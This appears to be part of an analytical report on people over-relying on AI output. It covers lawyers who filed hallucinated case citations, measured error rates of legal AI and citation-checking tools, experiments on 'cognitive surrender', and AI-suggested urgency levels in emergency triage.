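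The case shows that a lawyer at a firm that requires training can still file unchecked output. That fits Skitka's experiment, in which students told in training to verify every directive still obeyed about half of the wrong ones. But the case involves one motion from a firm that files many, and the training may have prevented other errors.

### A specialist tool and two public prosecutors

Schwartz used a general chatbot, but AI products built for lawyers can also hallucinate. In United States v. Farris, which the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit decided on 3 April 2026, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, an AI assistant from Westlaw. Vaquill AI, a company that sells legal data, quotes the court as warning that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers". UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites Farris as an example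 of hallucination by research systems that retrieve documents before answering.

The lawyer in Farris lacked one of the excuses available in Mata. Schwartz had no Westlaw account, but a lawyer who uses Westlaw's assistant can probably look up cases in Westlaw too. The assistant's connection to a trusted database may even make checking seem unnecessary. However, the lawyer's admission covers only which tool was used, not how reliable the lawyer thought it was.

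In Payne v. State, which reached the Georgia Supreme Court in 2026, a judge's order included false authorities that came from a prosecutor. The other side can challenge a false precedent in a brief before the judge decides, but once the precedent is in an order, it is part of the court's reasons. Lawyers who read the order later can reasonably assume that someone in the judge's office checked the authorities, so the error may be harder to notice even though it matters more.

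An invented precedent can go undetected for months when the opposing side doesn't see it. In an English case described in Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026), a senior prosecutor at the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) decided on 21 April 2026 to continue prosecuting a boy for an offence allegedly committed when he was 11. Her written record referred three times to a 2024 decision called R v J. The Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed the decision to prosecute six days later. The CPS did not disclose the record until 7 October, and the boy's lawyers then discovered that the cited decision did not exist.

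The prosecutor said she had meant R v JTB, a House of Lords decision from 2009. Rose (2026) reports in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* that the judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but rejected the boy's challenge, because they did not accept that the legal principles in the record were wrong. The judges did not say where R v J had come from, but according to Bot Mutiny, the Guardian understands that it came from an AI response during an internet search.

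This was the second such incident for the Crown Prosecution Service in a few months. In July it admitted citing invented cases in an extradition appeal. LawFuel's *Prosecution Lawyers to Apologise for Robot-Written Legal Submissions* (2026) puts the number of invented cases at two. The errors were found before the hearing and did not affect the result.

In the Mata, Sullivan & Cromwell and R v J cases, opposing lawyers found the errors after people on the same side had missed them. Opponents have a motive to look, and they have to find the cited cases to answer them, whereas a colleague can approve a document without opening any of them. LoDuca reviewed only what Schwartz had written, while a second radiologist examines the mammogram itself.

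Suppose a lawyer checking citations would miss one invented case in five, and a reviewer who opened every case independently would also miss one in five. Together they would miss one in 25. If the reviewer assumes the lawyer has already checked the cases and reads only for style, the two would miss one in five, the same as the lawyer alone. If the lawyer also checks less carefully because a review will follow, and misses two in five, adding the reviewer doubles the number of invented cases that get through.

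### How many cases there are

Damien Charlotin, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, maintains a public database of court decisions about hallucinated material, most of it false citations. Charlotin is a French lawyer and data scientist who teaches in Paris. He generally includes a decision only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on such material, but makes exceptions for some decisions in which AI use was alleged and not confirmed. His total has grown quickly:

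| Date | Decisions in the database |
|---|---|
| Late December 2025 | about 712 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 |

The December figure comes from Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), which reported that courts had written about 90% of those decisions in 2025. The United States accounted for 1,492 of the decisions listed in October. Charlotin finds American cases more easily because court information there is more accessible, so the figures are a poor basis for comparing countries. A separate British tracker, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), had reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases by late October.

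The running total of cases can only go up, so it is a poor measure of whether the problem is getting worse. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, gives Charlotin's figures for 2026, which are 462 cases in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to 23 November. Charlotin credits most of the decline to better AI models and tools. He told Robert he didn't think there were "that many cases, all things considered."

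Some of this decline may disappear as Charlotin finds more decisions. The four figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 decisions from before 2026, but the database contained only about 712 in late December. If the quarters are based on decision dates, he has since added about 230 older decisions, increasing the December total by a third. The fall from the first quarter to the third was 19%, so late additions could reverse much of it. The fourth quarter's drop looks larger, with about 200 cases expected at the current pace, but he has also had the least time to find decisions from that quarter.

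Better models could plausibly explain any real decline, although progress has not been steady. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* describes a test of free ChatGPT models. The GPT-4o versions improved on their predecessors, but GPT-5.1, released in 2025, did worse, with 6.57% of its citations false. Many people have since moved to newer models and to assistants that search for real cases before answering.

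### Lawyers and people without lawyers

Most of the decisions concern people who represented themselves. Vaquill AI downloaded the data on 12 October 2026 and counted 885 American entries involving such litigants (about 59%) and 587 involving lawyers (about 39%). The worldwide proportions seem to be similar. Hicks (2026) reports in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that more than 800 of more than 2,000 decisions involved licensed lawyers.

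Lawyers have the training to catch invented cases. Someone without legal training may not know that decisions have standard references, let alone where to look them up. Without a chatbot, that person may do no legal research at all.

Among American lawyers, Vaquill AI counted four entries dated 2023, 14 dated 2024, 207 dated 2025 and 361 dated 2026 by early October. The monthly average rose from about 17 in 2025 to 39 in 2026. This rise is consistent with the quarterly decline in Charlotin's figures, because cases could have climbed steeply in late 2025, peaked in early 2026 and then started to fall. But Charlotin's quarterly figures combine lawyers with everyone else, and Vaquill AI does not break down its figures for lawyers by quarter, so neither source shows whether lawyers' cases have started to fall too.

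Only 117 of the database's 587 American entries involving lawyers name the AI tool used. About 57 of these mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, and 30 to 40 mention products sold to lawyers, such as CoCounsel and Lexis. Digital Journal's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reported that hallucinations came most often from chatbots. This does not show that chatbots are riskier than specialist tools, because more lawyers may use chatbots. The entries confirm only that errors from both kinds of tool have reached courts.

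### What the count leaves out

An invented case enters the database only if a model invents it, a lawyer leaves it in, an opponent or judge notices it, and the court discusses it in a decision that Charlotin finds. A change at any of these steps can change the total. For example, if judges started ignoring false citations, the count would fall even though lawyers were checking no more carefully than before.

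Outsiders rarely learn of errors that are caught early. In Mata, the lawyers defending Schwartz and his firm accidentally listed three of the invented cases in their own brief's table of authorities, then noticed the mistake and corrected it. Outsiders know about this only because Castel mentioned it in a footnote to his order. A count of court decisions would also leave out a public letter of correction like Sullivan & Cromwell's.

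The decisions probably also overrepresent the easiest errors to detect. A quick search can show that a case does not exist, but someone has to read a real case to find out that it does not support the point made in a brief. Hicks describes research by the legal AI company Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes made needless concessions or relied on decisions that courts had set aside. Opponents have no reason to complain about a needless concession. If newer models invent fewer cases but still make these mistakes, the count could fall while lawyers accept just as much bad advice.

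Nobody knows how many filings lawyers have prepared with AI, so the count can't be turned into a rate. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* compares about 955 documented American cases with roughly 40 million court cases filed since January 2023, or one in about 42,000. But many of those 40 million cases will have involved no AI and no written legal argument, so they don't belong in the denominator. If American lawyers filed 100,000 AI-assisted documents in the period that produced the 361 entries for 2026, courts caught hallucinations in one out of 277. If they filed ten million, it was one in about 27,700.

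Surveys suggest that AI use is growing. In one that Hicks cites, 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms) said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If AI use in filings has grown too, a constant number of detected errors would mean a falling rate per AI-assisted filing. That would be a good sign for lawyers and their tools combined, but it would not show which had improved.

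The records also seldom show what a lawyer would have done without AI. In Mata, Schwartz might have paid for access to federal cases and found real ones, asked a colleague who knew the treaty, or filed a weak brief with no invented cases. Lawyers misquoted and misread precedents long before ChatGPT, and Sullivan & Cromwell's motion also contained manual errors.

Researchers could estimate the rate of citation errors by checking every citation in a random sample of recent briefs and briefs from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The older briefs would provide a baseline, and the count would include errors that no opponent noticed. To identify over-reliance on AI, researchers would also need to know which briefs lawyers had prepared with AI and what those lawyers had checked.

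## Why lawyers leave AI citations unchecked

Court records show that lawyers cited invented cases, but seldom show why the lawyers hadn't checked them. Some may have trusted the tool too much. Others may have run out of time, lacked access to a good database, or never carefully checked citations from any source. How plausible each explanation is depends partly on how much work checking takes.

### Five kinds of false citation

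A citation such as "Aves v. Shah, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993)" gives the parties, the volume and first page of the printed decision, the page that supports the lawyer's point, the court and the year. Any of these can be wrong, and a correct citation can still follow a sentence that the case doesn't support. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) sorted the errors they found in court filings into five kinds. The examples below come from filings, except for the example of a wrong page number, which the researchers planted in a brief.

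| Error | Example | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent case | "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which matches no real case | Look it up in a database |
| Mismatched name | "Tinch v. Video Indus. Servs." with a reference number that belongs to Dolberry v. Jakob | Look it up in a database |
| Wrong page | Page 511 instead of page 514 | Open a copy with page numbers |
| Misquotation | Words attributed to Chambers v. NASCO that aren't in the decision | Search the text of the decision |
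| Misrepresented content | Blackwell v. Eskin cited for a point about defamation that it doesn't discuss | Read the decision |

A lawyer who subscribes to Westlaw or LexisNexis can look up a citation quickly, but one without a subscription can't easily tell whether a failed search means the citation is fake or the database is incomplete. Liu and colleagues searched CourtListener, a free database, for 27,949 citations from federal appeal briefs written before ChatGPT, and about 10% were missing.

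If a chatbot invents 5% of the cases it cites and the database lacks 10% of real ones, then out of 1,000 citations, searches for 50 invented cases and 95 real ones will return nothing. About one in three failed searches will be for an invented case. If the chatbot invents only 1%, that falls to about one in eleven. As tools improve, a missing case is therefore more likely to be real but unpublished, the explanation Schwartz gave in Mata. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) makes the related point that the error rate a study reports depends on how complete its database is.

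### How often the tools are wrong

Companies that sell legal AI have promised reliability without showing evidence. Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, contrasted one of its products with AI that "just makes things up". Magesh and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested such products in May 2024. According to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research*, they found errors in 17% of answers from Lexis+ AI, 33% from Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and 43% from the general model GPT-4.

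Those products have since changed, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* describes 17 to 33% as the share of responses with false citations, but the count also included answers that misdescribed real cases. The figures are rates per answer, so they can't be compared directly with rates per citation.

The Princeton test of free ChatGPT models measured errors per citation. Liu and colleagues wrote 92 prompts by working backwards from real filings that cited invented cases, and gave them to eight successive models. About 25% of citations were false for the GPT-3.5 models, 1.23% for the best version of GPT-4o in 2024, and 6.57% for GPT-5.1. The researchers counted only non-existent cases and mismatched names, so the full error rates would be higher. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which a lawyer is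 less likely to recognise.

Late-2026 models differ widely in how often they invent citations. *NitiBench+* (2026) tested 33 models on Thai law, with all citations made from memory. The best models almost never cited a law or section that didn't exist, but GLM 5.3 Flash did so in 14.9% of its citations, and a version with extra legal training did so in 11.1%. These rates may not carry over to American cases, but they show that a lawyer can't judge a tool's reliability by its release date or by whether it is labeled as a legal tool.

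Lawyers can gain from using an AI tool that still needs checking, and people make errors without AI too. In a randomised trial by Schwarcz and colleagues, described by LLRX, 127 law students completed legal tasks. Those using Vincent AI, which retrieves documents from a legal database, produced about as many hallucinations as those using no AI. Those using OpenAI's o1-preview, without such a database, did better analysis but introduced hallucinations. In a separate test of tools from July 2025, legal AI products answered 78 to 81% of research questions correctly and ChatGPT with web search 80%, compared with 69% for lawyers.

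### A brief with thirty citations

Small error rates add up over a long document. If each citation has a probability *p* of being false, the chance that a brief with *n* citations contains at least one false one is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With 30 citations and GPT-5.1's rate of 6.57%, the chance is about 87%. At 1% it is about 26%, and at 0.1% about 3%.

The formula assumes errors are independent, but they probably cluster. LLRX reports that when users ask for support for a mistaken legal claim, AI tools often invent or misdescribe authorities instead of correcting the user. One weak argument could therefore produce several false citations. If false citations came only in batches of six, the number Mata's lawyers filed, a rate of 6.57% would put them in about a third of briefs, though the average would still be about two per brief.

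At two minutes each, looking up 30 citations takes an hour. A lawyer using GPT-5.1 would find something wrong in most briefs, which is a good reason to keep looking. With a tool that is wrong 1% of the time, three out of four checked briefs would contain nothing to find. The lawyer might reasonably begin to skip the check, although a quarter of the briefs would still contain a false citation. The table shows what could happen over 100 briefs, using invented figures for how much the lawyer checks and assuming that every check works:

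| Citations that are false | Citations the lawyer checks | False citations filed in 100 briefs |
|---|---|---|
| 6.57% | 95% | 10 |
| 1% | 50% | 15 |
| 0.1% | None | 3 |

Reducing the error rate from 6.57% to 1% makes the outcome worse, because errors become less than seven times rarer while the share left unchecked grows tenfold.

### Training and warnings

Armin Alimardani, a law lecturer at the University of Wollongong, describes in the Australian legal magazine LSJ a course in which students wrote a report on autonomous vehicles and were free to use AI. He gave them guidance, practical exercises and feedback, including on how to verify AI output. Of the 72 students on the course, 28 let him study their work.

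Several of the 28 students ignored the training. They rarely cited invented sources and more often attributed false claims to real ones. One student wrote that autonomous vehicles could remove up to nine out of ten cars in urban areas. In the source, that figure applied only to shared "TaxiBots" combined with high-capacity public transport in a mid-sized European city.

Alimardani suggests that the students experienced "verification drift", starting out cautious but checking less as they saw more polished answers. That is possible, but he had no comparison group and didn't measure how their checking changed over time. Some students may never have intended to check. He missed several of the errors himself when he first read the assignments, and found them only by spending several hours on each assignment.

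An experiment at Boston University tested whether warning people about ChatGPT's errors makes them check its answers. According to Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*, the researchers told students that ChatGPT tends to summarise academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex maths, then gave them tasks of both kinds. Students warned about summaries were significantly more likely to verify them. The maths warning had no significant effect, and few students checked those answers. Some said they already trusted ChatGPT's maths, and some said the time limit had kept them from checking.

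Other warnings have changed what people think of AI more than what they do with it:

- In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (2025), high school seniors solved maths puzzles with advice that was wrong half the time. They adopted 52.1% of the wrong suggestions, and a text explaining ChatGPT's limitations did not reduce that.
- In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, two experiments with 1,223 participants, a general warning lowered trust in AI-generated information but did not significantly reduce the influence of a misleading article. Correcting the misinformation afterwards did.

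A note that a particular case can't be found may therefore help a lawyer more than a reminder that AI makes mistakes.

People can also agree that checking matters without being able to do it well. In a survey reported in *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026), 91.6% of university students endorsed verification. One interviewee had accepted a wrong answer about tax law and concluded that judging AI output requires knowing the field. Practising lawyers should be better at this, at least within their own specialism.

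### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of reasoning for oneself. They tested for it with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In a classic puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

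In the first experiment, 359 people in a university laboratory answered seven such questions. One group worked alone, and the other could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot answer some questions correctly and give the tempting wrong answer to others, chosen at random. Those with access consulted it on just over half of the questions.

| Condition | Correct answers |
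|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available, giving right answers | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available, giving wrong answers | 31.5% |

Participants who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. This overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the tempting wrong answer anyway. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm. If the chatbot affected only people who consulted it, their accuracy fell by about 27 percentage points on average when it was wrong. Access to the chatbot also made people more confident, although about half of its answers were wrong.

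In another experiment, Shaw and Nave tested feedback and pay together on 450 people recruited online. Half of the participants learned after each question whether they had been right, and earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each correct answer. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the other group. They also followed its right answers slightly more often, so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. But they still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Shaw and Nave did not test pay and feedback separately, so it isn't clear which mattered more.

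Lawyers already have strong incentives to be right, but they get little of this feedback. If no opponent or judge notices a false citation, the lawyer who filed it may never find out. Checking is easier for lawyers, though, than it was for the participants, who could test the chatbot's answer only by solving the puzzle themselves. A lawyer can check whether a case exists without knowing anything about the legal question.

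None of these experiments tested practising lawyers. The closest participants were law students, and the rest were other students and members of the public.

### Misplaced trust, carelessness, deadlines or cost

In the Wharton experiments, participants who reported more trust in AI on a questionnaire were more likely to follow its wrong answers. But they filled in the questionnaire after the puzzles, so the trust they reported may partly reflect what they had just done.

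It is less clear whether the trust is specific to AI. Scientific American describes a 2026 experiment in which people classified images with guidance that was right half the time. When the guidance supposedly came from AI, participants with positive attitudes to AI did worse than those with less favourable ones. No such difference appeared when it supposedly came from people. But in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, a misleading article influenced readers whether they thought a human or an AI had written it.

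Lawyers often blame deadlines for unchecked citations. Liu and colleagues cite several cases in which lawyers told courts that they did not have time to check. But lawyers who say this are trying to avoid a penalty, and a busy lawyer may seem easier to forgive than one who never thought of checking.

Shaw and Nave tested the effect of time pressure on 485 participants. A limit of 30 seconds per question made people less accurate with or without the chatbot, but it did not make those who consulted the chatbot more likely to follow its wrong advice (72.3% with the limit, 74.6% without). A deadline may therefore cause errors without increasing trust in AI. The result is weak evidence about legal research, though, because a deadline there can leave no time for a separate check.

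The time that checking takes better explains why lawyers don't read cited cases than why they don't look them up. Suppose a lawyer would lose 40 hours to hearings, apologies and lost business if someone noticed a false citation, and that one in ten is noticed. Each false citation would then take up four hours on average. A two-minute lookup saves time overall if it exposes more than one false citation in 120, while reading a case for half an hour saves time only if more than one in eight is misdescribed. With GPT-5.1, where a lookup would expose about one citation in 15, even a lawyer who cared only about saving time should look up every case, but might not read them all.

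On these hypothetical figures, the cost of checking can explain why lawyers file misdescribed cases. It explains invented cases poorly, unless the lawyer has no affordable database or greatly underestimates how often the tool makes them up. Alimardani's students fit this pattern, since they rarely cited invented sources but more often misdescribed real ones. People don't usually make such calculations, but *Examining University Students' Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content (AIGC) Verification Intention* (2026) reports a survey in which students who saw checking as a greater burden were less motivated to protect themselves from AI errors.

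Lawyers could also file invented cases out of ordinary carelessness, without any special trust in AI. A lawyer who copied citations from a colleague's memo without opening the cases would rarely have filed an invented one, because colleagues rarely invent cases. The same habit is dangerous with a chatbot, which can invent cases. When Liu and colleagues checked excerpts from the older appeal briefs, they found more than ten mistakes by the original authors, mostly slips such as "216 F.3d 659" for "276 F.3d 659". The rise in invented cases since 2023 therefore does not show that lawyers have become less careful.

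To separate carelessness from misplaced trust in AI, researchers could give lawyers the same memo containing a few invented cases, tell half that a junior colleague wrote it and half that an AI did, and count how many citations each group looks up. Carelessness would lead both groups to check equally few citations, whereas misplaced trust in AI would lead the group told that an AI wrote the memo to check fewer.

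Lawyers may also leave citations unchecked because they trust the specialist product that supplied them. LLRX's *Teaching Legal Research in the Generative AI Era* argues that students who learn to regard a legal database as the gold standard extend that trust to its AI features, which search differently. This would help explain why lawyers file documents containing errors from tools like CoCounsel. But according to the review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), researchers have yet to establish that people scrutinise AI advice from an organisation less than they scrutinise other sources.

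### Checking citations with another AI

If lawyers skip checking citations because it takes too long, software could do some of it. Liu and colleagues built a test called LePhantomCite from 1,000 excerpts of appeal briefs, half of them with planted errors, and 300 AI-written summaries of court decisions. They gave several models access to CourtListener and web search and asked them to flag anything false. GPT-5 found the most errors, but Claude Opus 4.8, running in Anthropic's Claude Code software, raised far fewer false alarms.

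| Errors found | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent cases | 100% | 93.5% |
| Mismatched names | 100% | 83.8% |
| Wrong pages | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Misquotations | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Misrepresented content | 83.2% | 66.4% |
| All errors | 84.4% | 62.8% |
| Flags that were correct | 40.8% | 76.1% |

Both did well on invented cases, the errors that have embarrassed lawyers most. They did badly on page numbers, largely because free databases often leave them out. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and newer models will probably do better, but they still won't be able to read page numbers that a database omits.

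False alarms would be a bigger problem in practice than in the test, where about a quarter of the citations were false. In a brief with 30 citations of which 1% are false, GPT-5 would raise roughly ten false alarms if it made them at the same rate as in the test, and it would find a real error in only about one brief in four. Claude would raise about two false alarms per brief. A lawyer who has to dismiss ten false alarms in every brief may soon stop reading the flags.

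A checker with fewer false alarms is easier to use, but lawyers may also trust it too much when it flags nothing. A lawyer who catches 80% of errors by hand would miss 37% instead of 20% if they opened only the cases that Claude flags. With GPT-5, they would miss about 16%, provided they investigated every flag. If the lawyer still checked everything, and their misses were unrelated to the software's, the two together would miss about 7% with Claude and 3% with GPT-5. The readers in Alberdi's CAD experiment appear to have treated unmarked mammograms as safer than they were, and lawyers could do the same with unflagged citations.

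Using AI to check AI works only if the checker consults something other than its own memory. In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), 30% of the students' comments about verification described going back to the same model, for example by repeating the question or asking how confident it was. Schwartz similarly asked ChatGPT whether Varghese was real. The systems in the Princeton test searched for the court decisions, but GPT-5 reached its limit of 30 steps on 29.5% of the excerpts, sometimes before it had checked everything. It records which citations are confirmed, considered false or still pending, but a lawyer who sees only the flags could not tell a pending citation from a confirmed one.

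## AI-suggested urgency levels in emergency triage

A triage nurse has a few minutes to decide how urgently a patient needs care and, unlike a lawyer who doubts a citation, cannot look up the answer. In some emergency departments, software now suggests an urgency level. Hospitals using such software have reported good results, but nobody appears to have measured how often their nurses follow a wrong suggestion.

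### How nurses and software choose a level

American emergency departments most often use the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from level 1 (most urgent) to level 5. Severely abnormal vital signs are a reason to consider level 1 or 2, according to ACEP Now (2023), a magazine for emergency physicians. Nurses choose between levels 3, 4 and 5 mainly by estimating how many resources the patient will need. Staff see patients at levels 1 and 2 within minutes and often send those at levels 4 and 5 to a separate fast track. The 50 to 70% of patients at level 3 often wait a long time.

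Nurses working without AI often choose the wrong level. A study by Sax and colleagues of 5.3 million visits to 21 hospitals, summarised in ACEP Now, found that nurses had misjudged one patient in three. They gave level 1 or 2 to only 66% of the patients who needed life-stabilising treatment. In *Nurses' accuracy and self-perceived ability using the Emergency Severity Index triage tool*, 69 Swiss nurses rated 30 written cases each. They got 59.6% right and under-triaged 26.8%, rating them as less urgent than they were.

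TriageGO is a tool that three Yale New Haven emergency departments adopted, according to Beckman Coulter's *AI in Triage* (2023). Levin, Steinhart and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, describe how it produces a suggestion:

1. The software takes the patient's age, sex, vital signs, main complaint, current medical problems and means of arrival from the triage record.
2. Models built for each hospital estimate the probability of three outcomes: critical care (intensive care or death in hospital), emergency surgery and admission to hospital.
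3. If the probability of critical care or emergency surgery passes a threshold, the software suggests level 1 or 2. Otherwise, the probability of admission determines whether it suggests 3, 4 or 5.
4. Within seconds, the nurse sees the suggested level and a short explanation of which facts about the patient led to it. The nurse can then assign that level or another one.

Unlike hospital alerts tied to mandatory protocols, the tool leaves the nurse free to disagree. This freedom matters because the nurse can see things that aren't in the record, such as a patient who looks grey and sweaty. But the software may pick up a combination of slightly abnormal vital signs that often preceded intensive care in earlier patients, so either the nurse's judgment or the software's suggestion can be right when the two differ.

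### Three departments before and after

Taylor and colleagues reported the tool's results in the journal NEJM AI in 2025. They studied 174,648 visits, comparing the 180 days before each of the three departments introduced the tool with the 180 days after. The share of critically ill patients whom nurses rated as high urgency rose from 78.8% to 83.1%.

Levin and colleagues reused the data for an economic analysis, and their figures show how nurses' ratings changed:

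| Level assigned | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 27.3% | 24.9% |
| 3 | 48.8% | 39.7% |
| 4 or 5 | 23.9% | 35.4% |

Nurses gave about 22,700 patients a high-urgency level in each period, although visits rose by more than 9%, and they identified a larger share of the critically ill in the later period. Some of the researchers work for Danaher, the parent company of Beckman Coulter, which promotes TriageGO.

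These results are compatible with a lot of over-reliance or none. The improvement amounts to 43 more high-urgency ratings per 1,000 critically ill patients. The tool may have helped nurses identify 43 patients they would have missed, without causing them to miss any others. Or it may have helped them identify 100, while its low suggestions led them to under-triage 57 others they would have rated correctly alone. A before-and-after comparison can't distinguish between these possibilities, because different patients came in each period. Other things may also have changed between the periods, since the rollout ran from May 2021 to April 2023, during the Covid-19 pandemic.

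The cases of critically ill patients who still got level 3 or lower are just as hard to interpret. The nurse may have rejected a correct high suggestion, which would be under-reliance, or accepted a wrong low one. A nurse who accepted a low suggestion might have chosen that level without it.

The biggest change was the increase in patients at levels 4 and 5, so suggestions that wrongly rate urgency as low could do harm there. If a nurse sends a seriously ill patient to the fast track, the patient may be seen sooner than at level 3, but by staff who expect minor problems.

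### How often nurses override the software

Levin and colleagues say that nurses could choose a different urgency level from the one suggested, but don't report how often nurses did. Physician's Weekly describes a hospital where software calculated each patient's score on the Canadian Triage Acuity Scale and nurses occasionally changed it. Rare changes don't show whether the nurses were checking carefully, just as rare rejections of an AI's findings don't show whether radiologists were.

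A hospital could learn more by having nurses record their own urgency level before seeing the AI's suggestion, or by hiding the suggestion for a random sample of patients. But a hospital that believes the tool saves lives might be reluctant to switch it off for anyone.

Nurses may also agree with software for reasons other than trust. TechTarget reports that experienced nurses at a health system introducing another triage tool, KATE AI, worried about its inaccuracies and their liability. Managers worked with the nurses' union to assure the nurses that they would have the final say and would not get into trouble for overriding the tool. *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications* found that nurses in China had only a vague idea of their responsibilities when AI was involved in triage.

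Jiang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses’ intention*, surveyed 162 nurses at nine Shanghai hospitals who had used a triage AI for at least three months. Nurses who felt able to question or override the AI without blame viewed it more favourably. The survey did not measure nurses' decisions, so it can't show whether these nurses also caught more errors. But a nurse who expects blame for overriding the software, and none for agreeing with it, has a reason to accept an urgency level that looks wrong, even after better training in the tool's weaknesses.

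### Recommendations and flags

The wording of advice can change how strongly clinicians follow it. Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues recruited 438 clinicians and 516 people without clinical expertise for *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022). Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis line about a man in a mental-health emergency, and chose between sending medical help and calling the police. The instructions were to call the police only if the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied his race and religion, so one participant could read about a white man while another read the same call about a black man.

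One group decided without advice. The other four groups had advice from a language model, which was either unbiased or trained to favour calling the police for black and Muslim men. Some saw a recommendation, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help". Others saw a flag stating that the model had found a risk of violence, or no flag if it had not. The table gives odds ratios for clinicians calling the police, where 1 means no difference:

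| Advice | Black men compared with white men | Muslim men compared with other men | Police advised compared with not advised |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.85 | – |
| Unbiased recommendation | 0.72 | 0.98 | 2.74 |
| Biased recommendation | 1.54 | 1.49 | 2.82 |
| Unbiased flag | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.57 |
| Biased flag | 1.12 | 0.79 | 0.87 |

If clinicians would call the police for 30% of white men, an odds ratio of 1.54 means they would do so for about 40% of black men in the same situation. Clinicians who received no advice showed no such bias. Participants without clinical expertise were about as susceptible to biased recommendations as clinicians. This is good evidence that wrong advice changed decisions, because the calls were otherwise identical and the study included a group that received no advice.

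The evidence that flags prevented the harm is more mixed. Clinicians clearly followed the biased model less when it gave flags, since the margins of error in the last column don't overlap (1.81 to 4.40 for recommendations and 0.57 to 1.33 for flags). But the margin of error for racial bias with flags (0.76 to 1.65) includes the 1.54 found with recommendations. In *Subtle biases in AI can influence emergency decisions*, Nadis (2022) reports Adam's explanation that a description leaves people room for their own interpretation.

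Flags also weakened the influence of the unbiased model. Clinicians still followed its flags to some extent, but the other participants showed no clear response to them. Adam and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have ignored the biased model's flags because that model called for the police unreasonably often. If so, the clinicians were using some judgment about which flags to follow.

TriageGO suggests a specific urgency level, which is closer to a recommendation than a flag. A version with flags might warn that a patient is more likely to need intensive care and let the nurse choose the level. That could help nurses resist false alarms, but they might take the absence of a flag as reassurance about a seriously ill patient, as the mammogram readers in Alberdi's study seem to have done when there were no marks.

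### A chest-pain decision before and after advice

Doctors have had computer advice on chest pain for decades, because many electrocardiographs print a suggested reading beside the heartbeat trace. In experiments published in the 2000s, doctors made the same mistake as the computer more often when they saw the computer's wrong reading than when they read the trace alone.

Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, tested GPT-4's advice on what to do with a patient. Fifty American physicians watched an actor playing the patient describe feeling tired and short of breath after a walk, then better after a rest, and saw an electrocardiogram with subtle changes. They then answered four questions. After each one, they either saw GPT-4's advice or consulted it themselves, and could revise their answer.

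The first question was about triage. The right answer was to give a full dose of aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department, but only 12% of the physicians chose it at first. Another 62% chose an urgent stress test within two or three days, and 26% chose a return visit in a week. Goh and colleagues describe only the last group as under-triaging, but the stress test was also less urgent than the right answer, so 88% chose less urgent care than they should have.

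With the advice, average scores across the four questions rose from 47% to 65% among physicians who saw a white male actor and from 63% to 80% among those who saw a black female actor. Much of the gain came from the triage question. The physicians were clearly willing to change their first answers, but there was no comparison group that reconsidered without advice, so part of the improvement may have come from taking a second look.

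The AI's triage advice appears to have been right, so the experiment shows a benefit from following AI but can't measure over-reliance. Giving Goh's physicians wrong triage advice would not have revealed much about over-reliance either, because only six of the 50 had a right first answer that they could have switched to a wrong one. Trials in which doctors received deliberately faulty diagnoses from a chatbot test over-reliance more directly.

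When the researchers repeated the case with the May 2024 version of ChatGPT, it sometimes recommended the stress test. Most of the physicians had already chosen it, so the advice would have confirmed their mistake. The standard over-reliance rate excludes such cases, but they matter in triage, where nurses and doctors often start with the wrong urgency level and have less reason to reconsider if the AI agrees with them.

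### Nurses who received wrong predictions

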